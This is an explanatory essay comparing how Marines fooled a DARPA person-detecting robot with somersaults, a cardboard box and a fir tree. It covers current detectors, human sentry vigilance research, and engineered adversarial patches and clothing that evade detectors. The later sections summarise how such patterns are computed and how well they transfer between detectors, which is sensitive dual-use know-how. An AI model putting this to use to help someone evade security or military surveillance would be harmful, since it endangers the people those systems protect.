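At the traffic circle, the Marines also had the advantage of choosing their methods after the DARPA team had finished training the detector. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit to a method first, because the defender can then collect examples of it and train on them.

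Gilmer and colleagues also classify attackers by what they are free to change. Much research at the time let attackers make only slight changes to a given picture, but real attackers often have far more freedom. A spammer can write any message that still contains the advertisement, and the Marines could create any picture that included a Marine getting closer. They didn't have to look innocent, because the contest was decided by whether the robot detected them. Gilmer and colleagues warn that testing on held-out data, which engineers set aside from the same distribution as the training data, won't necessarily reveal such failures. If the DARPA team held back some of its pictures from the six days, those also showed people walking.

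A detector of this kind also gives no sign that anything unusual is going on. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a DARPA programme on AI in unfamiliar conditions, describes a simulated fighter jet controlled by an AI agent. The agent's task is to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missiles of a fixed range. When the experimenters increase that range, the missiles shoot the jet down. The agent doesn't detect the change and keeps sending aircraft along the same route, where they are shot down too. The robot's failure was harder to notice, because an ordinary detector outputs only scores for people and can't flag an input as unlike anything in its training data. When those scores stay below the threshold, the squad gets no alert, just as it would if the road were empty.

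## Would detectors of 2025 and 2026 be fooled by the same tricks?

A current general-purpose detector would probably detect the somersaulting Marines before they reached the robot. It would probably still miss the two under the cardboard box if the box covered them completely. The man with the fir tree might well evade it too, but there is little evidence on that.

Nobody appears to have repeated the contest with a newer detector or published a test of the box trick with any detector. The evidence has to come from experiments on posture, occlusion or camouflage alone, mostly for self-driving cars, building sites or rescue work.

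Many detectors of 2025 and 2026 use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors that anyone can download. The standard versions learn from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. COCO shows a far wider range of people than one squad of Marines could, but most of them are upright. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites a figure of about 85%.

Researchers often report average precision (AP) instead of recall at a single threshold. Precision, $p$, is the share of a detector's reports that are right, and AP averages it over the whole range of recall, $r$:

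$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Papers usually multiply this by 100, so a detector that found everyone and scored every real person above every false alarm would get 100. AP@50 counts a person as found under the usual half-overlap rule. COCO's version also averages over stricter overlaps, so it penalises loosely drawn boxes that would still have alerted a squad.

### The somersaults

Gritt Robotics builds robots for solar-farm construction sites, where workers often kneel or bend over. Its September 2026 paper, *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, describes a controlled test of how much such poses matter. The company's engineers rendered 200 building-site scenes by computer, then rendered them again with only the people changed. In one version, four digital human models stood upright. In another, the same models in the same places took poses that software had extracted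 from images of real workers, some of them kneeling or bent double.

The detector was YOLO11s, a small model that the engineers had trained further on 200 photographs from a public construction dataset. They set the confidence threshold at 0.45, which gave the best balance of recall and precision on another 50 photographs. The detector found 87.5% of the people in those 50 photographs.

Across 968 people in the rendered scenes, the detector found 54.6% of the standing figures. When the figures took the workers' poses, recall fell by about 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.4 to 20.3), to roughly 37%.

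A crouching figure is also shorter in the image, so the engineers checked whether height alone explained the drop. They selected 130 people who were mostly clear of each other and of the image edges, and found a gap of 29.2 points between standing and posed figures. The gap fell to 17.7 points when they shrank the standing figures to the height of the posed ones, and to 24.6 when they enlarged the posed figures to standing height. By that measure, height explains between a sixth and two fifths of the effect. The rest presumably comes from the change in outline and from how much of the body is visible.

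The engineers also tried OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which learns from large sets of images and captions and looks for whatever a text prompt names. With the prompts "person" and "worker", it lost 14.7 points over all 968 people and 10.0 points at matched height. On the 130 people in the clear, its confidence intervals included zero, so this smaller comparison is compatible with pose having no effect on OWLv2.

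These results all come from simulation, and the choice of digital humans mattered as much as their pose. When the engineers replaced their original digital humans with the four new ones, with both sets standing, recall rose by about 17 points. The direction of the pose effect is believable, but the percentages may not carry over to real soldiers.

In real photographs, much milder changes of posture have a smaller effect. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from vehicles in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. The difference barely changed when the researchers excluded people under 110 pixels tall.

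Unlike the work above, the tests in *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (Cao, 2026) involved upside-down people, in pictures rotated 180 degrees. The detectors included SAM 3, a large model from Meta that outlines whatever a short phrase names, and a copy of YOLO11m that Cao had retrained, partly on rotated pictures.

| Detector | AP, upright | AP, upside down | Empty pictures with a false alarm |
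|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, as downloaded | 62.1 | 27.1 | 3.6% |
| YOLO11m, retrained by Cao | 59.3 | 56.2 | 10.9% |
| SAM 3 | 65.6 | 51.6 | 11.5% |

The downloaded YOLO11m lost more than half its score on upside-down pictures, which fits what Alcorn and colleagues found in 2018 with fire trucks in odd orientations. The two models that did better on upside-down pictures also falsely detected people in about three times as many pictures with no people in them as YOLO11m did.

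Turning a whole picture over also puts the sky at the bottom, which wouldn't happen to a parked robot. Cao's results on MOYO, a collection of yoga poses, are closer to the Marines' case because the room stays the right way up. The downloaded YOLO11m found 95.2% of the people in MOYO. In about a fifth of the MOYO validation pictures, the torso is tipped more than 90 degrees from upright. If both figures describe the same pictures, the detector found at least three quarters of the people tipped that far, even if it missed no one else. On held-out pictures of acrobatics and martial arts, Cao's retrained copy found 95.8% of the people in one set and 97.5% in another.

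People doing yoga in a studio are easy to detect because the light is good and nothing blocks the view. In Ono's simulated rescue scene, the best conventional detector reached an average precision of only 53.8%, compared with 93.5% for a camera that recognises clothing by the light it reflects.

But these results are for single pictures, and a somersaulting Marine would appear in hundreds. If the detector had the 37% recall from the Gritt simulation and captured only ten independent frames of him in his last few metres, the chance of missing him in all ten would be $0.63^{10}$, or about 1%. Real frames aren't fully independent, but a tumbling man's pose changes completely within a second or two.

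That estimate assumes broad training. A 2026 detector trained only on pictures of upright people could still fail as DARPA's did. For *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night. They trained ten detectors on the recordings, then retrained them after removing everyone who was lying down from the training data. All ten used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and some added colour or thermal cameras. The table gives AP@50 for three of them.

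| Detector | Sensors | Walking, full training | Walking, no lying people in training | Lying, full training | Lying, no lying people in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 62.5 | 62.6 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour | 62.6 | 71.0 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| PaintFusion | Lidar, colour, thermal | 68.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

After that removal, no detector scored above 0.3 on people lying down. Scores on walkers mostly held steady or improved, so an engineer who tested only on walkers would have missed the problem.

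The collapse may look worse than it would have been for a squad using these detectors. They draw boxes in three dimensions, and a tall box around a man lying flat would overlap the correct box by far less than half. That detection would count as a miss, even though it would still have alerted the squad. Kramer and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

So somersaults would probably not fool a detector with broad training once the Marine was close enough to fill a reasonable number of pixels. They might still work at 300 metres, but at that distance the detector might also miss a Marine who was simply walking.

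### The cardboard box

Occlusion has better real-world data than somersaults do. The annotators of the European street photographs had marked 17 points on each pedestrian, such as ankles, elbows and eyes, and recorded whether each was visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues could therefore compare how often a detector missed people with a given point hidden and people with the same point in view. They call the difference the Equal Opportunity Difference (EOD), a measure borrowed from research on fairness. For a body point $j$,

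$$\text{EOD}_j = \text{MR}(j \text{ hidden}) - \text{MR}(j \text{ visible})$$

where MR is the miss rate, or one minus recall. If a detector missed 30% of people whose left ankle was hidden and 10% of people whose left ankle was visible, the EOD for the left ankle would be 20 points.

At a threshold of 0.25, the gap averaged over the eight detectors was 21.1 points for the ankles, knees and hips, 12.2 points for the wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose. These detectors seem to depend most on the legs, and a typical hard case is a pedestrian behind a parked car with only the head and upper body showing.

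The gaps can't be added together, because someone behind a car usually has their ankles, knees and hips hidden at once. An eye or a nose also counts as hidden when the person is facing away, and about half of all eyes in this collection are hidden. The small figure for the head therefore probably comes largely from people walking away from the camera, with the backs of their heads in plain view, so it doesn't mean that a detector can do without a head.

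The choice of detector made a large difference. Cascade R-CNN, trained specifically on pedestrians, missed 5.6% of people overall at that threshold, with a gap of about 6 points for hidden ankles. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose model, missed 18.9%, with a gap of about 33 points.

The threshold also mattered. YOLOv12-X missed only 5.5% of pedestrians when every candidate box counted, however low its score, and 51.3% when a box needed a score of at least 0.75. For nearly half of all the pedestrians, then, the model had drawn a box in the right place but scored it below 0.75. A squad could detect many of those people by lowering the threshold, if it could tolerate the false alarms.

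None of this helps much with two men who are entirely inside a box. Every pedestrian in the street photographs showed enough of their body for an annotator to mark the joints. When no part of a person is visible, a newer detector that works on single frames faces the same limit as the old one.

A detector that relies heavily on legs might respond to the two Marines under the box, because they couldn't easily walk without lifting it and showing their boots and shins. This is a guess, since the street study measured one body point at a time and didn't test people who were covered above the knee.

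The box would probably still work today against a detector that looks only for people in single frames, at least if the Marines kept the rim close to the ground as they shuffled along.

### The fir tree

A soldier's camouflage suit alone does little to stop a detector at close range. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025), Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested YOLOv4-tiny, a small and by then fairly old detector, on people in camouflage.

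They first pasted a picture of a man in a grey camouflage suit into photographs of Dutch dunes and of Amsterdam, shrinking him to represent greater distances. The detector's score reached 0.8 once he was about 60 pixels tall in the dunes and 40 pixels tall in the city. With the camera assumed earlier, a man 60 pixels tall would be about 50 metres away.

They also filmed a man in a Dutch woodland camouflage suit and a green helmet walking through a forest for 59 seconds. The detector found him in the "vast majority" of the 950 frames, although it analyzed each frame separately and did not use his movement. It did noticeably worse when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree.

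Van der Burg and colleagues don't give a recall figure for the film. Their first experiment counted any score above 0.0001 as a detection. If they kept that threshold for the film, some of the boxes counted as detections are very doubtful. A robot in the field would need a much higher threshold. The 14 frames they chose for a further test, to cover a range of scores, scored from 0.26 to 0.97.

Another of their results is closer to the Marine's trick. They digitally dressed the man in either a plain suit in the scenery's average colour or a suit covered with random blotches of many sizes in the scenery's colours. His average score was 0.85 in the plain suits and 0.55 in the blotched ones. Camouflage usually works better from further away, but with one of the blotched suits the man's score in the city scene rose with distance. The researchers attribute this to the pattern running across his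 arms and legs without following them, so that up close the detector no longer classified the large figure as a person.

Branches also break up the outline of arms and legs and cover parts of the body. If a real tree had the same effect, the disguise would work best in the last few metres, where the somersaulting Marines were most exposed. This is speculative, since the blotched suits existed only in edited photographs.

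Tests with real foliage tend not to involve a person carrying it. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, the people at a tree were sitting still and seen from the air. The nearest military test, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), uses 303 pictures of camouflaged military vehicles, 93 of them covered with foliage and 141 with netting. Most of the pictures are close-ups in which the vehicle is clearly visible, so the hard part is telling one type of vehicle from another.

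Computer vision has a research field devoted to camouflage, but it deals largely with animals. *CAMotion* (2026) lists the standard image collections, which range from 76 images to several thousand. One of the more varied, CAMO++, has 2,700 images of camouflaged humans and animals, covering more than 90 animal species. A moth on bark or a flatfish on sand matches the colours and texture of its background. The Marine's tree disguise stood out from the road, but it looked like a tree.

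How well the trick would work now depends mainly on what he left uncovered. If his legs showed below the branches, as they might with a small tree, the street photographs suggest that a current detector would have a fair chance of detecting him. If little more than his smile was visible, according to the book's account, he was nearly as well hidden as the men in the box and would probably still reach the robot.

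### Models that take a prompt

An ordinary detector looks for a fixed list of objects, but with an open-vocabulary detector the squad could ask for "person", "cardboard box" and "small tree" and get all three. With those prompts, OWLv2 or SAM 3 might well have reported the Marines' box, since a cardboard box looks unremarkable.

Someone has to think of the box beforehand to include it in the prompt, and the Marines could have used a wheelie bin or a sheet of plywood instead. A detector prompted to find everything a person could hide behind would report most of the objects on an ordinary street, and the squad would have to check each of them.

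A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, could in principle do without the list. An operator could ask whether anything in the scene might be hiding a person. A box in the middle of an empty road is odd enough that a good model might mention it. But there seem to be no published scores for such models on people hiding under boxes or behind trees they carry, so it is unclear how often the models would be right, or how often they would flag rubbish as a possible hiding place.

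The existing work on prompts and camouflage is quite different from that. *SDDF* (2026) introduces a test called OVCOD-D, which adds descriptions generated by large multimodal models to images from existing camouflage collections. Its baseline detectors are open-vocabulary models trained further on OVCOD-D, an advantage that a robot facing a trick for the first time wouldn't have had.

*Open-Vocabulary Camouflaged Object Segmentation with Cascaded Vision Language Models* (2025) uses features from a vision-language model to guide SAM, an earlier relative of SAM 3, in tracing the outline of a camouflaged object. The vision-language model then classifies what is inside the outline, with the rest of the picture as context. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on standard camouflage tests. However, the method needs some visible trace of an object to outline, and with the Marines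 hidden under a box, it could outline only the box.

Large models are also slow, although probably not too slow for this job. On a desktop graphics card, Cao's version of YOLO11m processes 246 frames a second, and SAM 3, which is 38 times slower, processes about six. That card can draw nearly 300 watts, a heavy load for a small battery-powered robot. If the robot's own computer were ten times slower than the card, SAM 3 would process a frame about every 1.5 seconds.

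A somersaulting Marine needs 17 seconds to cover the last 17 metres, which would give the robot about 11 looks at him. A Marine sprinting at six metres a second would cover the same distance in under three seconds, and the robot would get only one or two looks. To catch people on foot, a robot could run a small detector on every frame and use the large model only for occasional checks on anything that had changed.

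## Would a human sentry have caught the Marines?

Scharre thinks so. In a passage of *Four Battlegrounds* that Tangermann quotes, he calls the Marines' methods simple tricks "which a human would have easily seen through". He is probably right about a rested sentry who expects someone to approach, but the claim is much less certain for one who is several hours into a quiet night.

The Marines' test can't settle the question because, as far as anyone has reported, it didn't compare the robot with a human. Nobody was asked to stand sentry in the traffic circle, or to watch the robot's camera feed and call out when they saw a person. The closest evidence is Root's remark about the giggling, which implies that people near the robot could hear the two Marines in the box. But those people knew the Marines were coming and were presumably there to watch, which is easier than sentry duty. Someone watching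 a silent video feed wouldn't have heard the giggling.

### What an alert person has to go on

People can recognise a moving body from very little visual information. The psychologist Gunnar Johansson demonstrated this in 1973, in an experiment that Blake and Shiffrar (2007) describe in *Perception of Human Motion*. He attached small lights to an actor's joints and filmed the actor so that only the lights showed. A single frame looks like meaningless dots, but when the film runs, viewers see a person and can tell what the person is doing. About a dozen dots are enough, and viewers can manage with less than a tenth of a second of film. They can also pick out a walker among moving dots that far outnumber the walker's own.

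Many viewers can recognize a human figure without being told to expect one. For *Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations*, researchers showed 100 people a walking figure made of dots and changed the figure's size at random from frame to frame. They asked for a written description and said nothing about people or actions. Sixty percent reported a human figure, compared with 27% of another group, who saw the figure hold a single pose while changing size.

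This skill is weaker when the body is upside down, as a somersaulting Marine's is for part of every roll. The Association for Psychological Science's *Up, Down, Right, Left* describes an experiment in which viewers could almost always tell which way a walker made of 11 dots was facing, even among 100 stray dots. They lost the ability when the researchers inverted the whole display. Blake and Shiffrar add that telling viewers to expect upside-down people doesn't help.

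In daylight, though, a sentry could see a real Marine's arms, boots and uniform, which is much more than dots, and people are good at recognizing solid objects in strange positions if they have time to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed computer-rendered objects, either upright or rotated, to 24 people and several neural networks. Each had to choose between two names for the object, so guessing would score 50%. The table covers five networks that process only images.

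| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With no time limit, people took two seconds on average, and rotation did not reduce their accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the networks, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that had fooled another network. On the rest, people were still close to perfect and the best of the five networks scored 82%. One vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 97.7% on all the rotated objects, so the gap was already closing in 2024. The test used objects rather than people, and naming an object in the middle of a blank screen is easier than finding one in a landscape. Still, a sentry would probably need only two seconds to recognize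 a tumbling man, and would have minutes to look at him as he covered 300 metres.

At long range, the sentry can also see finer detail than the camera assumed earlier. The centre of a healthy eye can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, and each pixel of that camera covers about twice that angle. A man standing 300 metres away would be 10 pixels tall in the camera's image, but about 20 of these smallest details tall to the eye. Binoculars would let the sentry see detail several times finer.

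People may also make better use of a poor image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and neural networks at recognising objects in distorted pictures. People often did better than the networks under heavy blur, though the networks typically did better on clear pictures. In 11 of the 65 distortion conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. They saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, according to Ollikka and colleagues, so a sentry who can keep looking should do better.

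None of this helps with a closed box, which hides the body and most of its movement. A sentry has to rely on knowing that boxes don't move by themselves. If one keeps getting closer, either the wind is pushing it or someone is inside, and giggling from the box would tell him which. He would also know that a fir tree doesn't belong in the road. He doesn't have to work out the trick, only find the object odd enough to shout at it or go over and check.

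### Performance and competence

A robot that has learned to find people doesn't necessarily have any of this everyday knowledge. In the book, Task & Purpose reports, Scharre warns against "mistaking performance for competence". Performance is how well a system does a particular task, and competence is the broader understanding we would expect of a person who did it equally well. If a Marine could spot nine out of ten people walking past, his sergeant would reasonably assume he could also spot a man crawling, riding a bicycle or sitting under a blanket, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of a detector with the same score.

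The phrase probably comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Brooks (2015) used it in the title of an essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He wrote that chess programs play better than any human but can't explain their moves in general terms or teach the game. In an example closer to the Marines' case, a neural network might correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, yet also label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby". Any person, he wrote, would see at once that it was a collage. Brooks later made the general point on his website that when people hear a machine has performed some task, they credit it with the whole ability that the task seems to require.

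Scharre may have taken the phrase from Brooks, since the wording and the argument match. The two terms were already a familiar pair in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky had used "competence" in the 1960s for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for what the speaker does with it.

The distinction between competence and performance is hard to apply, partly because nobody can observe competence directly. We infer it from performance on a wider range of tasks, so saying that the DARPA robot lacked competence mostly means predicting that it would fail at things its makers hadn't tried. That prediction would have been correct. But people can also fail at tasks they are competent to do. A sentry who knows that boxes don't move on their own may still fail to notice a moving box at four in the morning.

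### What a long watch does to a sentry

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock-like dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to complete it without mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*.

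People's performance had clearly declined after the first half hour, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of the research since. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller.

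Psychologists still disagree about the cause, and the answer affects which Marines would get through. Let $H$ be the share of real signals that a watcher reports, which is the watcher's recall, and $F$ the share of non-signals that the watcher reports by mistake. Signal detection theory separates two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the watcher can tell signals from everything else. The criterion, $c$, is like a detector's confidence threshold, and a watcher with a high criterion needs a lot of evidence before reporting a signal.

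Some early experiments found that sensitivity fell during a watch, while others found only a higher criterion for reporting a target. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that the watcher stops attending for a while by dozing, daydreaming or looking elsewhere. A sleeping sentry will miss both a man somersaulting in plain view and a box, while a sentry whose criterion has risen will still report the man but may dismiss the box.

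### When nobody ever comes

Most sentries go whole nights without seeing an intruder, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a mock baggage search, in which people looked for tools among other semi-transparent, overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

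The increase doesn't necessarily mean that people see worse. Suppose their false alarm rate was 5% when tools were common (an invented figure). With $H = 0.93$, $d'$ is about 3.1. If $d'$ stays the same while $H$ drops to 0.70, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.5%. These people would be just as good at telling tools from other objects, but much less willing to say "tool".

This is roughly what the research as a whole has found. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. A sentry who has woken the squad twice for a fox might likewise want to be surer before waking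 them a third time.

Professional training doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or airport security officers). In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common, they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than had been missed during normal work.

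Adding a second sentry may help less than one would hope. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving searchers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

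The size of the effect on a real sentry is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned the result of every trial, but a sentry who ignores a noise rarely learns what it was. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. The laboratory tasks are also harder in one important way, because a pointer's double step is over in a moment, while a Marine crossing 300 metres of open ground is in view for minutes.

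Expectation matters as well as fatigue. People can fail to notice something in plain view if their attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, many viewers counting basketball passes don't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A sentry told to watch for armed men on foot might likewise pay little attention to a box by the kerb.

A human sentry in the traffic circle, though, would have faced few of these problems, because the contest took place on a single day and everyone knew intruders would come. If DARPA had tested a sentry there, he would probably have done very well, but his score would have been a poor guide to his performance on an ordinary night on guard.

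### Who might get past a tired sentry

The somersaulting pair would be the least likely to get past a human sentry. During a five-minute approach, a sentry who turned slowly through a full circle every 30 seconds would look in their direction about ten times. Even if he missed them on 30% of those looks, the rate at which people missed the rare tools, and each look were independent, the chance of missing them every time would be $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. This assumes that he is awake and that the night is not too dark for him to see them.

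A sentry who takes the box for rubbish the first time he sees it will probably do so again, particularly if it moves only when his back is turned. On an empty road he would still have a good chance of noticing that it had come closer, and an alert sentry probably would. Two quiet Marines might well reach him on a street full of rubbish, late in his watch.

The tree disguise is the hardest to judge, because soldiers do stalk alert observers under foliage. Good public figures on how often a sentry spots a man behind cut branches are hard to find. Snipers train in suits covered with local vegetation while instructors search for them with optics, and some succeed, but a sniper may take hours over the approach, keeps low, and crosses ground where his suit matches the plants around him. Poor light would also help, since Blake and Shiffrar report that people are worse at recognising human movement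 when it is dim, at the edge of their vision or abnormally slow. A Marine who crept forward at dusk with other firs behind him could plausibly get past a tired sentry, and perhaps an alert one. The Marine in Root's story walked, and he probably had no other trees to blend in with.

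## How does improvised deception compare with engineered attacks, and has it worked in war?

The Marines hid behind whatever was lying around, or tumbled, and needed no access to the robot's software. Researchers with access to a detector can compute a printed pattern that makes it miss a person standing in plain view. In published tests these patterns now work fairly well, sometimes even against detectors that weren't used to design them. But they take much more preparation than a cardboard box, and they don't hide the wearer from a human.

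The disguises reported from the war in Ukraine are mostly cheap, such as old tyres, paint and dummies. Many experts have explained why these should work or why they should fail, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often they did either.

### How researchers compute a pattern

During training, a program keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the detector. To compute an engineered pattern, researchers do this the other way round. They freeze a finished detector, place a trial pattern on pictures of people, and let a program change the pattern's colours little by little in whichever direction lowers the detector's score:

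$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\, s_f(x \oplus_t \delta) \,\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is a picture of a person, and $s_f$ is the score that the detector $f$ gives that person. $\oplus_t$ means that the program puts the pattern on the person under conditions $t$, such as angle, distance or light. The program averages over many conditions because a pattern that worked in only one photograph would fail as soon as its wearer moved.

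The program usually has to trace how each change of colour affects the score, so it needs access to a detector's inner workings. An attacker who can't get the enemy's detector can compute the pattern on a publicly available one and hope that it also works on the enemy's. Researchers call this transfer.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) believed they were the first to attempt this kind of engineered attack on the detection of people. Earlier attacks targeted stop signs, which are much easier because they all look alike. The 2019 attack used a patterned patch about 40 centimetres square, held in front of the body, to fool YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise it still found 87% of them, so most of the effect came from the computed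 design rather than from covering part of the body.

Those figures come from patches that the researchers pasted into photographs. For the printed version, they offered only a video and their judgement that it seems to work "quite well". The patch tended to fail when it was off-centre, and it didn't transfer well to detectors with a very different design. One variant, which they computed partly to suppress the label "person", came to look like a teddy bear. They suggested that an intruder could carry such a patch on a small cardboard plate, which somewhat resembles what two of the Marines did with a box.

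### From a placard to a whole outfit

A patch on the chest is hidden when its wearer turns round, so later researchers spread the pattern over whole garments. Zhou, Chan and colleagues designed a shirt, trousers and a hat for *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025). They started from photographs of Southeast Asian-style clothes, whose busy designs would still look plausible when altered, and simulated how the cloth would fold as a man walked. Then they printed the outfit and filmed people wearing it in 200 short clips.

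They scored the result by the average share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer. They also used a much stricter measure, the share of clips in which it missed the wearer in every frame.

| Test against YOLOv3 | Frames evaded | Clips evaded throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-rendered, whole outfit | 94.7% | 73.6% |
| Filmed, whole outfit | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Filmed, without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |

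The last column would matter more to a squad, since a single detected frame can be enough for a robot to raise an alert. By that standard the outfit failed in about six clips out of ten, even though it worked in 86% of frames. A robot that waited for several detections in a row would miss the wearer more often. If eight wearers each had a 39.6% chance of evading detection, all eight would succeed about 6 times in 10,000. All eight Marines evaded detection, though against a different and probably much weaker detector.

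The hat mattered more than the European street photographs would suggest, where detectors seemed to depend mainly on legs. The camera angle may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues computed their pattern for cameras looking down at 40 to 70 degrees, as a camera on a building might, and from that angle the head and shoulders make up much of a person's outline.

The camera angle also limits how far the outfit's results apply to a robot in a traffic circle, which would view people from roughly their own height. In the rendered tests, the outfit evaded detection in about 97% of frames at 50 degrees but 87% at 40, the lowest angle tried. AdvCaT, an older camouflage print that had worked near eye level in its designers' tests, evaded detection in only 21% of frames at 40 degrees. The simulated wearer also always walked, at about a metre a second. Somersaulting would have taken the pattern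 outside the conditions for which the program had computed it, and this kind of distribution shift can hurt an attacker as well as a detector.

The counting rules make these patterns look slightly more effective than they are, because a badly placed box counts as a miss even if the detector finds the person. Zhou and colleagues found that their rendered outfit evaded detection in 96% of frames under the usual half-overlap rule, and in 87% when almost any overlap counted as a detection.

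### Does a pattern work on a detector it wasn't computed for?

An attack computed against one detector now often works on others, up to a point. Zhou and colleagues used only YOLOv3 to compute their outfit, but on film it also evaded YOLOv8, a newer detector in the same family, in 84% of frames. It evaded Deformable DETR, which has a quite different design, in 63%.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) assembled a pattern from small computed tiles so that it would pass for ordinary camouflage. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. They put the pattern on a 3D model of a person pasted into street scenes in sunshine, rain, dusk and darkness. They report an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors dating from 2015 to 2026, compared with 12.6% for a patch of the 2019 type. They also made real clothes from the pattern and report that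 these worked at various distances and angles.

*VFACamou* (2026) reports less consistent results. Its pattern, computed using a detector called Faster R-CNN, succeeded against that detector 93% of the time, but only 66% of the time against YOLOv8 and 40% against YOLOv3. An older patch succeeded against YOLOv8 in 48% of cases and against YOLOv9 in 0.1%. If that drop is typical, a routine software update could make a soldier's expensive disguise useless without his being able to tell.

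It is hard to say how far to trust these percentages, because results for the same method differ between papers. AdvTexture, a clothing pattern from 2022, evaded YOLOv3 in 81% of frames when Zhou and colleagues tested it, but *VFACamou* reports a success rate of 12% against the same detector. Different cameras, poses and counting rules probably account for much of the gap. Even so, a method whose measured success varies this much between laboratories is too unreliable for a soldier to stake his life on. Each team also found that its own new pattern beat older ones under test conditions it had chosen.

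Engineers can try to harden a detector against patterns, but *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) claims that one outfit defeated several such defences. The physical tests used only two wearers, so they provide little evidence about people with other builds or ways of moving.

### The suit and the box compared

A printed suit is inexpensive to make once somebody has designed it. The main costs are skilled people and computing, and the computing is modest by military standards. Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one type of high-end consumer graphics card. An army could easily afford this, but the Marines' methods were cheaper still. Their box was probably rubbish, their tree was free, and the somersaults required no equipment.

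To design a suit, an attacker needs some detector to compute it on and a fair idea of the enemy camera's viewing angle. The Marines needed only a rough idea of what the robot had been trained on.

One advantage of the suit is that its designer can test it on a dozen detectors before anyone wears it outside. A soldier who improvises usually has no detector to practise on, so he finds out whether his disguise works when he gets close to the robot.

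A well-closed box should work against other detectors better than any printed pattern, because it hides the person whatever the detector. A tree disguise hides the person less completely. A printed pattern exploits something that particular detectors have learned, and another detector may not have learned it. Somersaults have a similar limit, since they depend on a gap in one detector's training data.

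A colour print also has little effect on a thermal camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes made to deceive visible and thermal cameras at once. Five volunteers wore them in groups of two to four, and the researchers report that the clothes evaded several detectors that combine visible and thermal images. So a second sensor makes an engineered attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Cardboard also blocks thermal radiation, at least until the people underneath warm it.

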